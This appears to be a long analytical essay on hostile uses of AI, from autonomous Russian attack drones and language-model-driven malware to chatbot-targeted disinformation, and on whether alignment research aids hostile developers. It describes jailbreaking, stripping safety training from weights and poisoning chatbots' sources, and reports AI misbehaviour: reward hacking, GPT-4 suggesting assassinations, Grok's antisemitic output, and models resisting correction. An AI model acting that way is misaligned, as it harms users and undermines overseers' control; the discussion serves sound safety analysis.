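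The V2U, a small attack drone that Russia has used since early 2025, seems to go further. Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that Ukraine's defence intelligence agency took one apart and said it could search for and choose targets by itself. Its computer was a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and machine vision, mounted on a Chinese circuit board. According to Bondar, the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, an object-recognition network that anyone can download. The drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had a modem for mobile-phone networks, but those it recovered that October and November had no means of communication, so nobody could have been flying them remotely.

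Ukrainian intelligence also found a Jetson computer in a Shahed-type drone in June 2025. The Shahed is an Iranian design that Russia builds in large numbers as the Geran. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, the agency noted "potential AI capabilities". The hardware alone is evidence of little more than that, because a camera and a fast processor make automatic targeting possible but could also just improve the video that an operator sees. In August 2026, the agency reported another Jetson in a new cruise missile, the S-71M.

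American companies designed much of this hardware. Bondar analysed 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems. American firms accounted for 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory, while Chinese firms accounted for less than 9 per cent of all the components. These percentages are based on where each company has its headquarters, not on who sold the part to Russia. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

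Nvidia says that it doesn't sell the Jetson in Russia and can't track modules after their first sale. Modules evidently still reach Russia, because the one in the S-71M dated from March 2025, three years after the West imposed sweeping restrictions on exports to the country. The cheapest version costs $249, and many students and small companies buy Jetsons, so they are much harder to keep from an army than the data-centre chips that export controls mostly target.

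### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported that August that the drone had been choosing its own target. According to Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and pick out something to hit there, probably the propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

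The drones that Russia was testing over the city appear to have flown without anyone steering them. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the half-dozen that flew together that day transmitted no radio signals. They also carried Jetson modules, which the Russians had not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images that kept the drones on course and the code that specified which kinds of object to attack.

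The missing antennas are hard to explain if a person was controlling the drone. The claim that it was selecting among targets, rather than flying to a fixed point, depends more on the code, for which we rely on the Ukrainian experts' account. Reporters photographed the modules from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The newspaper didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

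Bondar told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. Her April study had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U. It describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. The two statements may be consistent, since casualties can include the injured. The earlier case also relies more on how the drones behaved, which is weaker evidence than code from a recovered computer.

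Russia appears to be extending the technology to larger weapons. In December 2026, the military analyst Rob Lee said that AI-equipped Molniyas were striking Zaporizhzhia and AI-equipped Gerans were attacking Kyiv, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). He expected Russia to add AI to more drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027, but said that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. Zaporizhzhia's defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software, and have hung about 240 miles of netting to stop drones that still find their targets.

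### How many, and how many get through

Russia launched 7,947 Molniya and Lancet drones from 29 October to 4 November 2026, or more than 1,100 a day, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures in UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet"*. In all of September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets, or fewer than 90 a day. The counts come from different sources and may not cover the same launches, but a difference this large probably reflects a real increase.

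The General Staff says that Ukraine stopped 7,225 of the drones, nearly 91 per cent, which would mean that about 720 got through that week. An army has reasons to overstate the success of its defences, and the figures don't show how many of the drones used machine vision in their final approach. Still, they suggest that machine vision solves only one of an attacker's problems. It protects a drone from jamming, but a Molniya is slow and clumsy, and UNIAN's *Russia has begun using new Molniya-13 attack drones* reports that experts consider interceptor drones the best defence against it.

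### Ukraine's parallel systems

Ukraine uses the same methods, and its companies sell guidance software that can be added to many kinds of drone. The best-known estimate of its effect comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study also by Bondar. She estimated that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) quotes a version in which a unit often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is the same estimate in different terms, since one hit in eight or nine attempts is about 12 per cent.

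According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, the estimate draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and drone manufacturers. Interviews can't rule out that crews used the new drones on easier targets or gave them to better pilots, and manufacturers want to sell their software. The improvement is probably real, because the software deals with jamming, which causes many misses, but its size is much less certain. Applying the figure to Russia would also be a mistake, because its drones, pilots and opponents are different.

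Ukraine has been experimenting with autonomous targeting too. Its Hornet drones fly to an area over 100 miles away and then look for Russian vehicles. Their software learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, according to the weapons expert Nick Brown, quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

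The Zaporizhzhia drone was objectionable partly because it chose its own target, but mostly because someone had trained it to recognise petrol stations and sent it to one in a city.

### A language model inside malware

Russian hackers have also used a general-purpose model. In July 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, found malware in emails that appeared to come from a ministry and were sent to government officials. The malware, called LAMEHUG, was designed to steal information. Malware normally contains its commands, but LAMEHUG sent written descriptions of tasks to a language model, which wrote the commands. According to The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025), the model was a version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

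CERT-UA attributed the attack, with only moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence (Security Affairs, *LameHug*). Later accounts tend to leave out this qualification. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, attributes the malware to APT28 without stating a confidence level. It also calls LAMEHUG the first known malware to build AI directly into an attack in this way.

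Although this was a first, the public accounts don't show that the model helped the attackers steal anything they couldn't have stolen otherwise. An experienced hacker could have written such commands in advance. Google found in February 2026 that AI had not fundamentally changed what state hackers, including Russia's, could do. Most of what has been published since then catalogues or analyzes the original case.

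The hackers behind LAMEHUG ran Qwen through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models and also runs them for users. Their account could therefore be banned, as with any rented model, and a defender could notice the traffic. A group that lost its access could still run the same model on its own server, as Kimsuky did with its models.

### Writing for chatbots

Russia's best-known attempt to influence other people's AI is the Pravda network, around 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that they published at least 3.6 million articles a year and suggested that the articles were aimed at chatbots. A developer might collect the articles as training data, or a chatbot might find them when it searches the web.

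In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the network had spread, and it asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a leading question, and as someone who wanted to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of their 450 answers. They linked to the network's articles in 56 answers.

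Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reached a much less alarming conclusion in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots and found that about 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation. About 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable or the claim disputed. They thought the remaining problem came from "data voids", topics that reliable sites hardly cover. If only a Pravda site has written about an invented scandal in a small town, a chatbot that searches for it will find that site.

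The two results can be reconciled because NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to push, and some of its prompts asked for disinformation outright. Its figure is best read as how often chatbots fail a deliberately difficult test. An ordinary user would probably encounter the problem much less often. Neither study establishes that the articles changed what a model learned in training, because a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page that was not in its training data. The chatbots have changed a good deal since 2025, so either figure could now be too high or too low.

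If the network works mainly through search, developers can do a lot to counter it by ranking its sites lower or excluding them. This is one hostile use of AI where the security of well-meaning companies' own products matters directly.

### GigaChat and Yandex

Russia has its own language models. The state-controlled bank Sber makes GigaChat, and Yandex, the country's main search company, makes a competing family of models. In November 2025, Sber released the weights of a GigaChat model with about 700 billion parameters, which it said it had trained from scratch. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro by starting from the weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models and training it further.

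Building on foreign models seems to be common in Russia. According to Bondar, Russian developers build applications for the government and the military on the American model Llama, the French Mistral, and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. This fits poorly with Putin's demand in November 2025 that defence and the security services rely only on domestic AI, though a model with Chinese weights and Russian fine-tuning may still count as domestic for official purposes. The reliance on foreign models also means that the quality of Russia's military software depends partly on what foreign companies choose to publish.

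Computing power is the plainest sign of Russia's distance from the frontier. The national strategy aims to raise the country's capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second) by 2030. At the 10¹⁵ operations a second used earlier for an H100 chip, the target equals 1,000 chips. Supercomputer ratings often use more precise arithmetic, at which an H100 is about 15 times slower, so the target could instead mean about 15,000 chips. Even that may be fewer than a frontier developer uses to train a single model. The official figure may, however, leave out private data centres.

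Sanctions are one reason for the gap, since smugglers can supply modules for drones far more easily than they can fill a data centre. Emigration is another. In December 2022, Russia's digital development minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold its Russian business in 2024 and went on to build AI data centres in the West under the name Nebius.

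The government wants universities to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from about 3,000 in 2022. Many of those graduates will also have good reasons to emigrate, but Russia can keep improving its drones even if its best researchers leave.

### What the drone over Zaporizhzhia required

That drone had a camera, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars, stored pictures of the ground and software trained to recognise a few types of object. None of its known components required a frontier model. Object recognition of this quality has been available for years, and people use it to count cars and inspect pipelines.

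Most of the people who developed those parts presumably meant well, and they had little chance of preventing this use. Nvidia could watch its resellers more closely, but a module is easy to remove from a second-hand robot. The developers of YOLOv5 can't take back a program that is already on countless computers. Better refusal training wouldn't have helped either, because a network that draws boxes around propane tanks doesn't receive requests it could refuse. The drone also wasn't misaligned in the sense used here, since it was trying to do what its operators wanted when it hit the wall.

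For weapons like this, the objection's premise about access is close to true. How much the AI adds to the harm is a separate question. Russia was killing Ukrainian civilians long before its drones could choose targets. A single Russian attack on 2 December 2026 killed 24 people, according to Ukrainian interior ministry figures that UNN reported. Machine vision makes cheap drones harder to jam and more likely to hit, but Russia could already attack cities without it.

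## Whether alignment research helps hostile developers

Hostile developers need AI that follows orders. The LAMEHUG malware would have been useless if the Qwen model had ignored its instructions. The missile group in northern Yemen could use Claude instead of programmers because Claude mostly writes the code its user asks for. Models follow instructions this well because developers trained them to, partly with methods from alignment research.

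The claim that alignment research does harm starts from the idea that, if anyone can use its findings about making AI obey, the research may make hostile developers more dangerous.

### Yum's argument from easy alignment

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, makes this case against the proposal to build AI as language agents. A language agent is a program built around a language model, and it keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in text files that people can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, argued that building AI this way would make it easier to align.

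Developers face three familiar problems when they train AI. First, they often use a numerical reward, which is easy to get wrong. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick, and it flipped the brick over. Second, a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. One system that learned to open chests where keys were scarce kept collecting keys when there were plenty. Third, it is hard to tell why a neural network does what it does. With a language agent, a person can instead state the goal in a sentence and read the plan.

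Yum grants that this may well work, and his argument depends on it:

1. Language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions.
2. If so, they also make it easier to align AI with intentions that are likely to harm humanity.
3. If so, they make harmful AI systems more likely, and are probably more detrimental than beneficial.

Therefore, language agents make harmful AI systems more likely and are probably more detrimental than beneficial.

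Supporters of language agents can hardly deny that these agents make alignment easier, since that is why they recommend them. It is also hard to deny that easier alignment would help developers with harmful intentions. A method that worked only for decent goals would avoid this problem, but developers can give a language agent a bad goal in plain English as easily as a good one.

Yum thinks people would then build more harmful systems, partly because armies, repressive governments and criminals all have strong incentives to do so, and some of them will believe they are only defending themselves. He also argues that well-aligned AI is more useful, so dangerous people will want it more. He adds that merely believing alignment has become easy could encourage them to try.

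### Yum's replies to his critics

Yum doubts that language agents could be restricted to responsible users, because hackers steal software and malicious people can pass a screening by pretending to be responsible. As of late 2026, a simpler reason for doubt is that companies publish capable models, so nobody has to steal them.

Developers could also train the agents to refuse harmful requests. Yum points out that people get around refusals. He describes a journalist who couldn't get ChatGPT to write a phishing email but then easily got a convincing technical support note urging her editor to install a system update. He doesn't think such measures are useless, and the accounts Anthropic has closed since then suggest he was right. But these measures do very little against someone who has the model's weights.

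Other critics might say that misaligned AI is already so dangerous that deliberately harmful AI adds little risk. Yum replies that a system aligned with a destructive purpose will almost always try to do damage, whereas misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, as when a program for writing Christmas carols produced nonsense.

The objection most relevant to hostile states is that they can already align AI well enough for their purposes. Yum thinks easier alignment would mainly help people who can't program, but would also help powerful organisations, whose systems can learn the wrong goals too. An organisation that wanted to build a bioweapon with AI might hold back for fear of errors, but being able to read the system's plans could reassure it.

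This seems right about groups that are still learning, such as Kimsuky. It is less clearly right about a state with experienced AI engineers, who could probably work out a lot on their own.

### More likely is not the same as worse overall

Yum's third premise combines the quite plausible claim that easier alignment makes harmful AI more likely with the claim that easier alignment does more harm than good, which is much harder to show. Cheap cars probably help some bank robbers get away, but few people conclude from this that cheap cars are bad overall.

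Yum gives three reasons for the stronger claim. First, some harms are irreversible, and a bioweapon could conceivably end humanity, whereas no benefit of AI guarantees that humanity survives. Second, useful systems, such as those for detecting cancer, have to pass tests and satisfy regulators, while malicious people can deploy theirs at once. Third, doing damage is generally easier than sustaining a benefit. He compares the situation to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make and a ban is almost impossible to enforce.

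Yum calls these considerations speculative, and he thinks it would be rash to conclude that we should avoid language agents entirely.

*Is Alignment Unsafe?* is a reply to Yum by Kirk-Giannini, one of the two people who proposed language agents. Kirk-Giannini agrees that malicious use is a serious risk, and one that reducing the risk of misalignment may sometimes increase. But he points out that we have to compare a world that adopts an alignment strategy with one in which AI research continues at its normal pace without it. Many of the good and bad outcomes Yum lists for well-aligned AI, which include better cancer detection and more surveillance, depend on advances in computer vision and language models that would happen anyway.

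Yum's list also omits the catastrophe that a misaligned AI could cause, which language agents are meant to prevent. To show net harm, he would have to argue that alignment adds more expected harm from malicious use than it removes from AI that nobody controls. His examples of comical failures don't support that argument, because people who worry about misalignment are worried about advanced systems that competently pursue the wrong goal.

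I think this answers Yum's argument for the claim about net harm, though it doesn't prove the opposite or refute the claim about likelihood. Kirk-Giannini gives no probabilities either, and one would have to calculate how much extra misuse would cancel the benefit.

### Could an AI be aligned with everyone?

Friederich argued in 2023 that the danger follows from what alignment means. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him as writing that "completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do what its operators want". They use AGI to mean AI that surpasses people in virtually every cognitive ability. Anyone with sole control of such a system would have more power than any present technology provides, and plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much.

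Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that whom an aligned system threatens depends on whom it is aligned with. The system gives no weight to the aims of anyone outside the group whose goals it serves, so it threatens those people. That is nearly everybody if the group contains only a dictator and his friends, but nobody if it contains every being whose interests matter morally. The definition of alignment therefore doesn't imply misuse.

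This works logically, but the members of such a large group want incompatible things, and somebody has to decide how the AI should settle their conflicts. An AI that settled them fairly would sometimes have to refuse the person giving it instructions, so it would be closer to a value-aligned AI than to the obedient one Friederich had in mind. A hostile developer also chooses who belongs to A, so the people running a weapons programme can leave out their enemies.

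Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept something close to this. They note that in practice many people may be able to overwrite a system's behaviour, so even those the original developer included could become victims of misuse.

How easily someone can misuse a system may also depend on whether its goals change when its principal's do. Suppose a general asks an AI to plan the defence of his country, and the AI's goals match his. A year later he decides to conquer a neighbour. If the alignment was static, meaning only that the goals matched at the time, the AI keeps its old goals and may be no use for the conquest. If the alignment was dynamic, the AI's goals change with his, and he can rely on it throughout a long campaign.

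Static alignment makes long-running misuse harder, but for the same reason it can turn into misalignment. If the general had instead come to regret a bad plan, the AI would have carried on with it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind of alignment current methods produce. Training a model to follow whatever instruction comes next seems to produce dynamic alignment, while training it on a fixed set of preferences seems to produce a more static kind.

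### Who can use which method

The argument so far has been mostly conceptual, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also examined alignment methods. They argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because alignment makes AI behave predictably enough to be useful.

To train a model from human feedback, a developer usually trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then adjusts the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure works whoever the raters are and whatever they prefer, so a state could hire raters who share its ideology and tell them what to reward. A newer, simpler version skips the reward model and trains directly on the raters' comparisons.

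Other methods replace most of the human ratings with written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses, a language model criticises and revises answers according to a list of principles, and its judgments then guide the training. A developer who wants different behaviour can edit the list, which takes less work than collecting new ratings.

In their 2022 paper introducing constitutional AI, quoted by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues admitted that their method helps developers get whatever behaviour they want from a model, including developers who want to build "pernicious systems". This is good evidence that the method is dual-use, because its inventors had an incentive to present it favourably, but it isn't evidence that anyone had used it for harm.

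Developers can also change a model's behaviour by editing its internal representations. As a network processes text, its units produce numerical values called activations. Researchers train a small classifier to recognise the pattern of activations that goes with a trait such as honesty, then insert that pattern as the model runs to make it more honest. They can use the same technique to make it less honest or more inclined to seek power.

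A hostile developer's options depend on how much of the model it controls. The table adds two kinds of control, which developers apply before and after the training just described.

| Method | Access needed | Who has that access |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the pre-training data | The whole training process | A state or company that trains its own model |
| Human feedback | The weights, or a service that lets customers fine-tune | Anyone who has downloaded or stolen a model, and some paying customers |
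| Written principles | The weights, or a service that lets customers fine-tune | Anyone who has downloaded or stolen a model, and some paying customers |
| Editing internal representations | The activations | The developer, and anyone who has the weights |
| Hidden instructions and output filters | Control of the running model | Whoever offers the model to users |

So a state that downloads an open-weight model is in nearly the same position as the company that made it. It can't change what the model learned in pre-training without a lot of computing power, but it can use everything else in the table. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) cites an experiment in which researchers with a model's weights used consumer computers to remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars.

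A customer without the weights still benefits from some of the training. Developers usually want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful, honest model is more likely to give a poisoner correct advice, and harmlessness training is meant to prevent this. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before training it to be harmless. A tester of the version between these stages pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI, and the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. Both stages were alignment work, but a hostile developer would want only the first.

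There is less evidence that hostile states run such training themselves. Genians found no sign of fine-tuning on Kimsuky's server, and Russia's target-recognition networks aren't designed to follow instructions. In known hacking cases, the attackers mostly used models that others had already trained to be helpful. Alignment research probably helped these attackers through the finished models they used.

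### Refusal training for censors

Censorship provides the clearest evidence that governments use alignment methods for their own ends. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of billions of users.

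Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". China's internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe. Developers also need 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This is the same refusal training that a Western company might use for requests for bomb-making instructions, with questions about the party added to the list of forbidden topics.

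Chinese developers also censor at other stages. They filter politically sensitive material out of the training data, and the party's main newspaper has been building a collection of approved text for training. Some systems appear to check answers after the model has written them. Journalists at the Financial Times watched the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal.

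This shows that a government is already using the methods in ways that many of their inventors would reject. It is weaker evidence that alignment research has made China more repressive. China censored newspapers and search engines long before it had chatbots, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can ban the models it dislikes. Keyword filters are also much older than alignment research. The research probably makes the biggest difference by letting the government allow a capable chatbot while limiting what it will discuss. Without reliable refusals, the government might have had to choose between allowing a chatbot that discusses censored topics and allowing none.

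The case also casts doubt on a hopeful suggestion from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. They think that research on robustness, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when users attempt to trick it, may have no direct path to a misuse catastrophe, because it doesn't give the model new goals. That seems right if the developer is decent and the user isn't, but a censor also wants a model that users can't trick. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view on which jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's refusals, are a kind of insurance for people living under censorship. If that view is right, every improvement in robustness weakens that protection.

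Ball and Hackemann think alignment research should continue because it is needed to prevent serious harm, especially as AI acts with less supervision. They also call for independent tests of what models suppress and for competition between developers. People can run those tests even if a model's developer refuses to cooperate, but users in China may have no uncensored model to switch to.

### The bad principal problem

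Guest and colleagues call it a bad principal problem when the person or body an AI is aligned with wants to misuse that AI. Better alignment then makes matters worse, because the AI becomes more helpful to someone who intends harm.

The problem depends on whether whoever is misusing the AI is also its principal, the party the model is meant to be aligned with. When a customer asks ChatGPT for help with a weapon, the principal is OpenAI, which doesn't want its model to help, so better alignment with OpenAI makes the model more likely to refuse. If a weapons programme trains its own model or retrains a downloaded one, the programme becomes the principal, and better alignment makes the model more dangerous.

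Two people can disagree about whether the same research prevents misuse, and both be right, because they have different misusers in mind. The one who says it does may be thinking of criminals with ChatGPT accounts, while the one who says it doesn't may be thinking of a totalitarian government with its own models.

Better alignment also makes AI less risky for malicious principals to use. Guest and colleagues point out that these principals, like anyone else, will be less willing to use a system prone to catastrophic accidents. One might therefore hope that hostile governments have only unreliable AI.

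I doubt we should hope for unreliable AI to deter a hostile state. A government that cares little about foreigners might use a system that is just reliable enough for its own purposes and still dangerous to everyone else. Guest and colleagues describe a similar danger with companies. A developer won't release a very badly aligned system, because an accident would hurt the developer too, but it may release a somewhat better one whose risks fall mostly on other people. In the same way, unreliability might deter a hostile state from using the worst systems, or it might only add accidents to the harm the state intended. Which happens would depend on how unreliable the AI was and how much the government minded the risk of accidents.

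Their main remedy is to keep bad principals from having powerful systems by controlling access to large computing clusters and to the weights of the most capable models.

### An AI that accepts correction

Another possibility is to build AI that resists bad principals by itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect a model with decent goals to defeat most attempts to misuse it if it is far more capable than the people making them.

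This conflicts with another aim of safety research, making AI corrigible. A corrigible system lets people correct it, for example by retraining it or changing its goals. Developers have good reason to want that, because they may give a system the wrong goal and notice only later. But if anyone who controls the system can correct it, so can a thief. The weapons programme retrains its model with the same techniques that a conscientious developer would use to fix a mistake.

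If a developer makes a model that resists all retraining, the weapons programme can't remove its refusals, but the developer can't repair the model either, so any errors in its values stay. A model that accepts correction only from certain people would have to identify who is correcting it, and someone who has stolen the weights controls everything the model receives. This restriction also wouldn't help if the authorised people were the problem, or if a government forced them to cooperate.

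Commercial pressure pushes in the same direction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask who would want an assistant that deliberately resists doing what its user asks. The Pentagon did not want one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry most that alignment will make a system controllable enough to carry out people's plans without making it good at resisting misuse. The open-weight models that hackers already use are a mild version of this.

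For current models, I still prefer correctable AI, since nobody knows how to give a model values so reliable that we would never want to change them. But correctable AI behaves well only as long as decent people control it.

### When harmful training spreads

So far, techniques that make a model easier to control have also helped people who want to misuse it. But there is some evidence that training a model for harm can backfire. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model for one narrow harm can make it behave badly much more widely, which they called emergent misalignment.

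If this happened reliably, it would be a real nuisance for a hostile developer. If the weapons programme trained a model to deceive foreign officials, the model might then start to deceive the programme's own scientists, who could no longer trust it. The model would be misaligned in the sense used here, because its principal never intended it to lie to the staff.

Something similar has happened in public, through instructions rather than training. Elon Musk disagreed with some answers from Grok, his company's chatbot, and said he would fix them. According to Ball and Hackemann, the changes apparently came from Grok's hidden instructions, which at one point told it to be more "politically incorrect". Grok then produced antisemitic answers, praised Hitler and disputed the number of people killed in the Holocaust. A small adjustment had much wider effects than its author presumably wanted. But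 a company can rewrite hidden instructions at once, without the retraining needed to undo bad training.

I doubt that emergent misalignment protects us much from hostile developers. They can test their models and retrain the ones that misbehave, just as other developers do. They also rarely need a malicious model. Most of the state hackers described earlier wanted translations, working code or a convincing CV, which a helpful model with weak refusals will provide without any training in harm. Emergent misalignment also doesn't affect narrow systems, such as a network that recognises tanks, because they have no wider behaviour to corrupt.

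The effect matters more for ambitious projects, in which a hostile state wants a capable agent to do harmful work for a long time without supervision. That state would have to solve a version of the alignment problem. Research on how to keep the effects of narrow training from spreading would then also be dual-use, because it could help the state get an obedient agent as well as protect an ordinary company from an embarrassing accident.

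### What hostile developers would otherwise lack

Whether research helps a hostile developer depends on what the developer would have had without it. The methods for training on human feedback and written principles are already public, so stopping alignment research now wouldn't take them away. Companies would also have kept looking for ways to make their models follow instructions, since customers pay for that. Guest and colleagues suspect that some publicly funded alignment work merely replaces what companies would have done anyway. Such work adds little to safety or to what a hostile state can do.

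New methods are a more serious concern, especially if they make it much easier to control AI that works by itself for weeks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment methods, if they work as intended, probably raise the chance of a misuse catastrophe, though they admit this is speculative. They think social measures, such as slowing races between developers, more often lower the risks of both misuse and misalignment.

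Researchers can also choose projects that help hostile developers less. Guest and colleagues advise public funders to prefer work that greatly reduces large risks relative to the usefulness it adds. They also suggest sharing some dual-use findings only with groups that work on reducing risks, but then careful developers outside those groups can't use the findings either.

By this standard, methods for keeping dangerous biology out of the training data look better than methods for making models more obedient. A weapons programme gains little from a model that never learned the biology needed for a weapon. But a censor could use the same filtering methods to remove information about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

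## What alignment is worth when others build harmful systems

Even if alignment research doesn't help hostile developers, a critic can argue that it is worth little because one of them will cause a catastrophe anyway. Nobody knows how likely that is, but simple arithmetic shows how the risk from hostile developers interacts with the risk from misalignment.

### Two risks and some invented numbers

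Let m be the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment and h the chance of one from hostile use over the same period. If the two catastrophes are independent, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − m)(1 − h).

All the numbers that follow are invented. Let m be 0.20 and h be 0.10. The chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.72. Perfect alignment would cut m to zero and raise that chance to 0.90, a gain of 0.18. In general, the gain from perfect alignment is m(1 − h). The table varies h and keeps m at 0.20.

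| Chance of hostile catastrophe (h) | Chance of avoiding both, as things are | With perfect alignment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hostile developers reduce the value of alignment, but they eliminate it only if a hostile catastrophe is certain. The critic is right that alignment would achieve little in a world like the one in the fourth row. However, the critic's argument depends on our living in such a world, and the evidence about North Korea and Russia is far too weak to show that we do.

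By the same reasoning, the gain from eliminating hostile use is h(1 − m), which is 0.08 if h is 0.10 and 0.40 if h is 0.50. Someone who believes h is 0.50 has a good reason to work on hostile use instead of alignment, provided that progress is about as easy there. Each kind of work also makes the other more valuable. Without any risk from hostile use, perfect alignment would be worth 0.20 instead of 0.18, because no future saved by alignment would then be lost to hostile use.

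### When alignment raises the other risk

Now suppose that alignment research helps hostile developers, as the alignment-misuse tradeoff implies, so that it cuts m from 0.20 to 0.05 but raises h above 0.10. The research is still worth doing if 0.95 × (1 − h) is more than 0.72, which is true until h reaches about 0.24. So it would have to more than double the risk from hostile use before it did net harm.

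That is a comfortable margin, but it is much smaller under other assumptions. If the research cuts m only to 0.15, it does more harm than good once h passes about 0.15. The margin also shrinks if hostile use was already likely. If h starts at 0.50, a rise of eight percentage points cancels the benefit of cutting m to 0.05, compared with fourteen points in the earlier example.

Partial success is the most worrying case. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a "worst of both worlds", in which alignment barely reduces the chance that AI takes over but makes it obedient enough for someone to cause a catastrophe with it once. If m, the chance of a takeover, fell only to 0.18 and h, the chance of catastrophic misuse, rose to 0.15, the chance of avoiding both would drop from 0.72 to about 0.70. They think alignment could also be good enough to prevent a takeover without making catastrophic misuse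 likely. Which outcome we get is an empirical question.

Partial success in alignment can increase the risk of catastrophe even if nobody is hostile, because a developer may release a somewhat safer system that it would otherwise have held back, as Guest and colleagues warned. For example, suppose a system would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if released, so there is only a 10 per cent chance that its developer will release it. The overall risk is 5 per cent. If alignment work cuts the danger on release to 10 per cent and the developer then releases the system for certain, the overall risk doubles to 10 per cent, even though the system is five times safer.

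Guest and colleagues also worry that methods that work on today's AI could create a false sense of security about later systems. Their example is the Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which was blatantly misaligned. Microsoft could apparently have made it behave better with existing methods. They suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, since the chatbot did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. They still expect support for alignment to be highly beneficial if its funders guard against these problems.

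### If the risks are connected

Misalignment and hostile use are probably not independent, partly because they share causes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that competition between companies or states encourages reckless development, which makes every kind of accident and misuse more likely. The two catastrophes would then tend to threaten the same possible futures, and preventing one does no good in a future that the other ruins.

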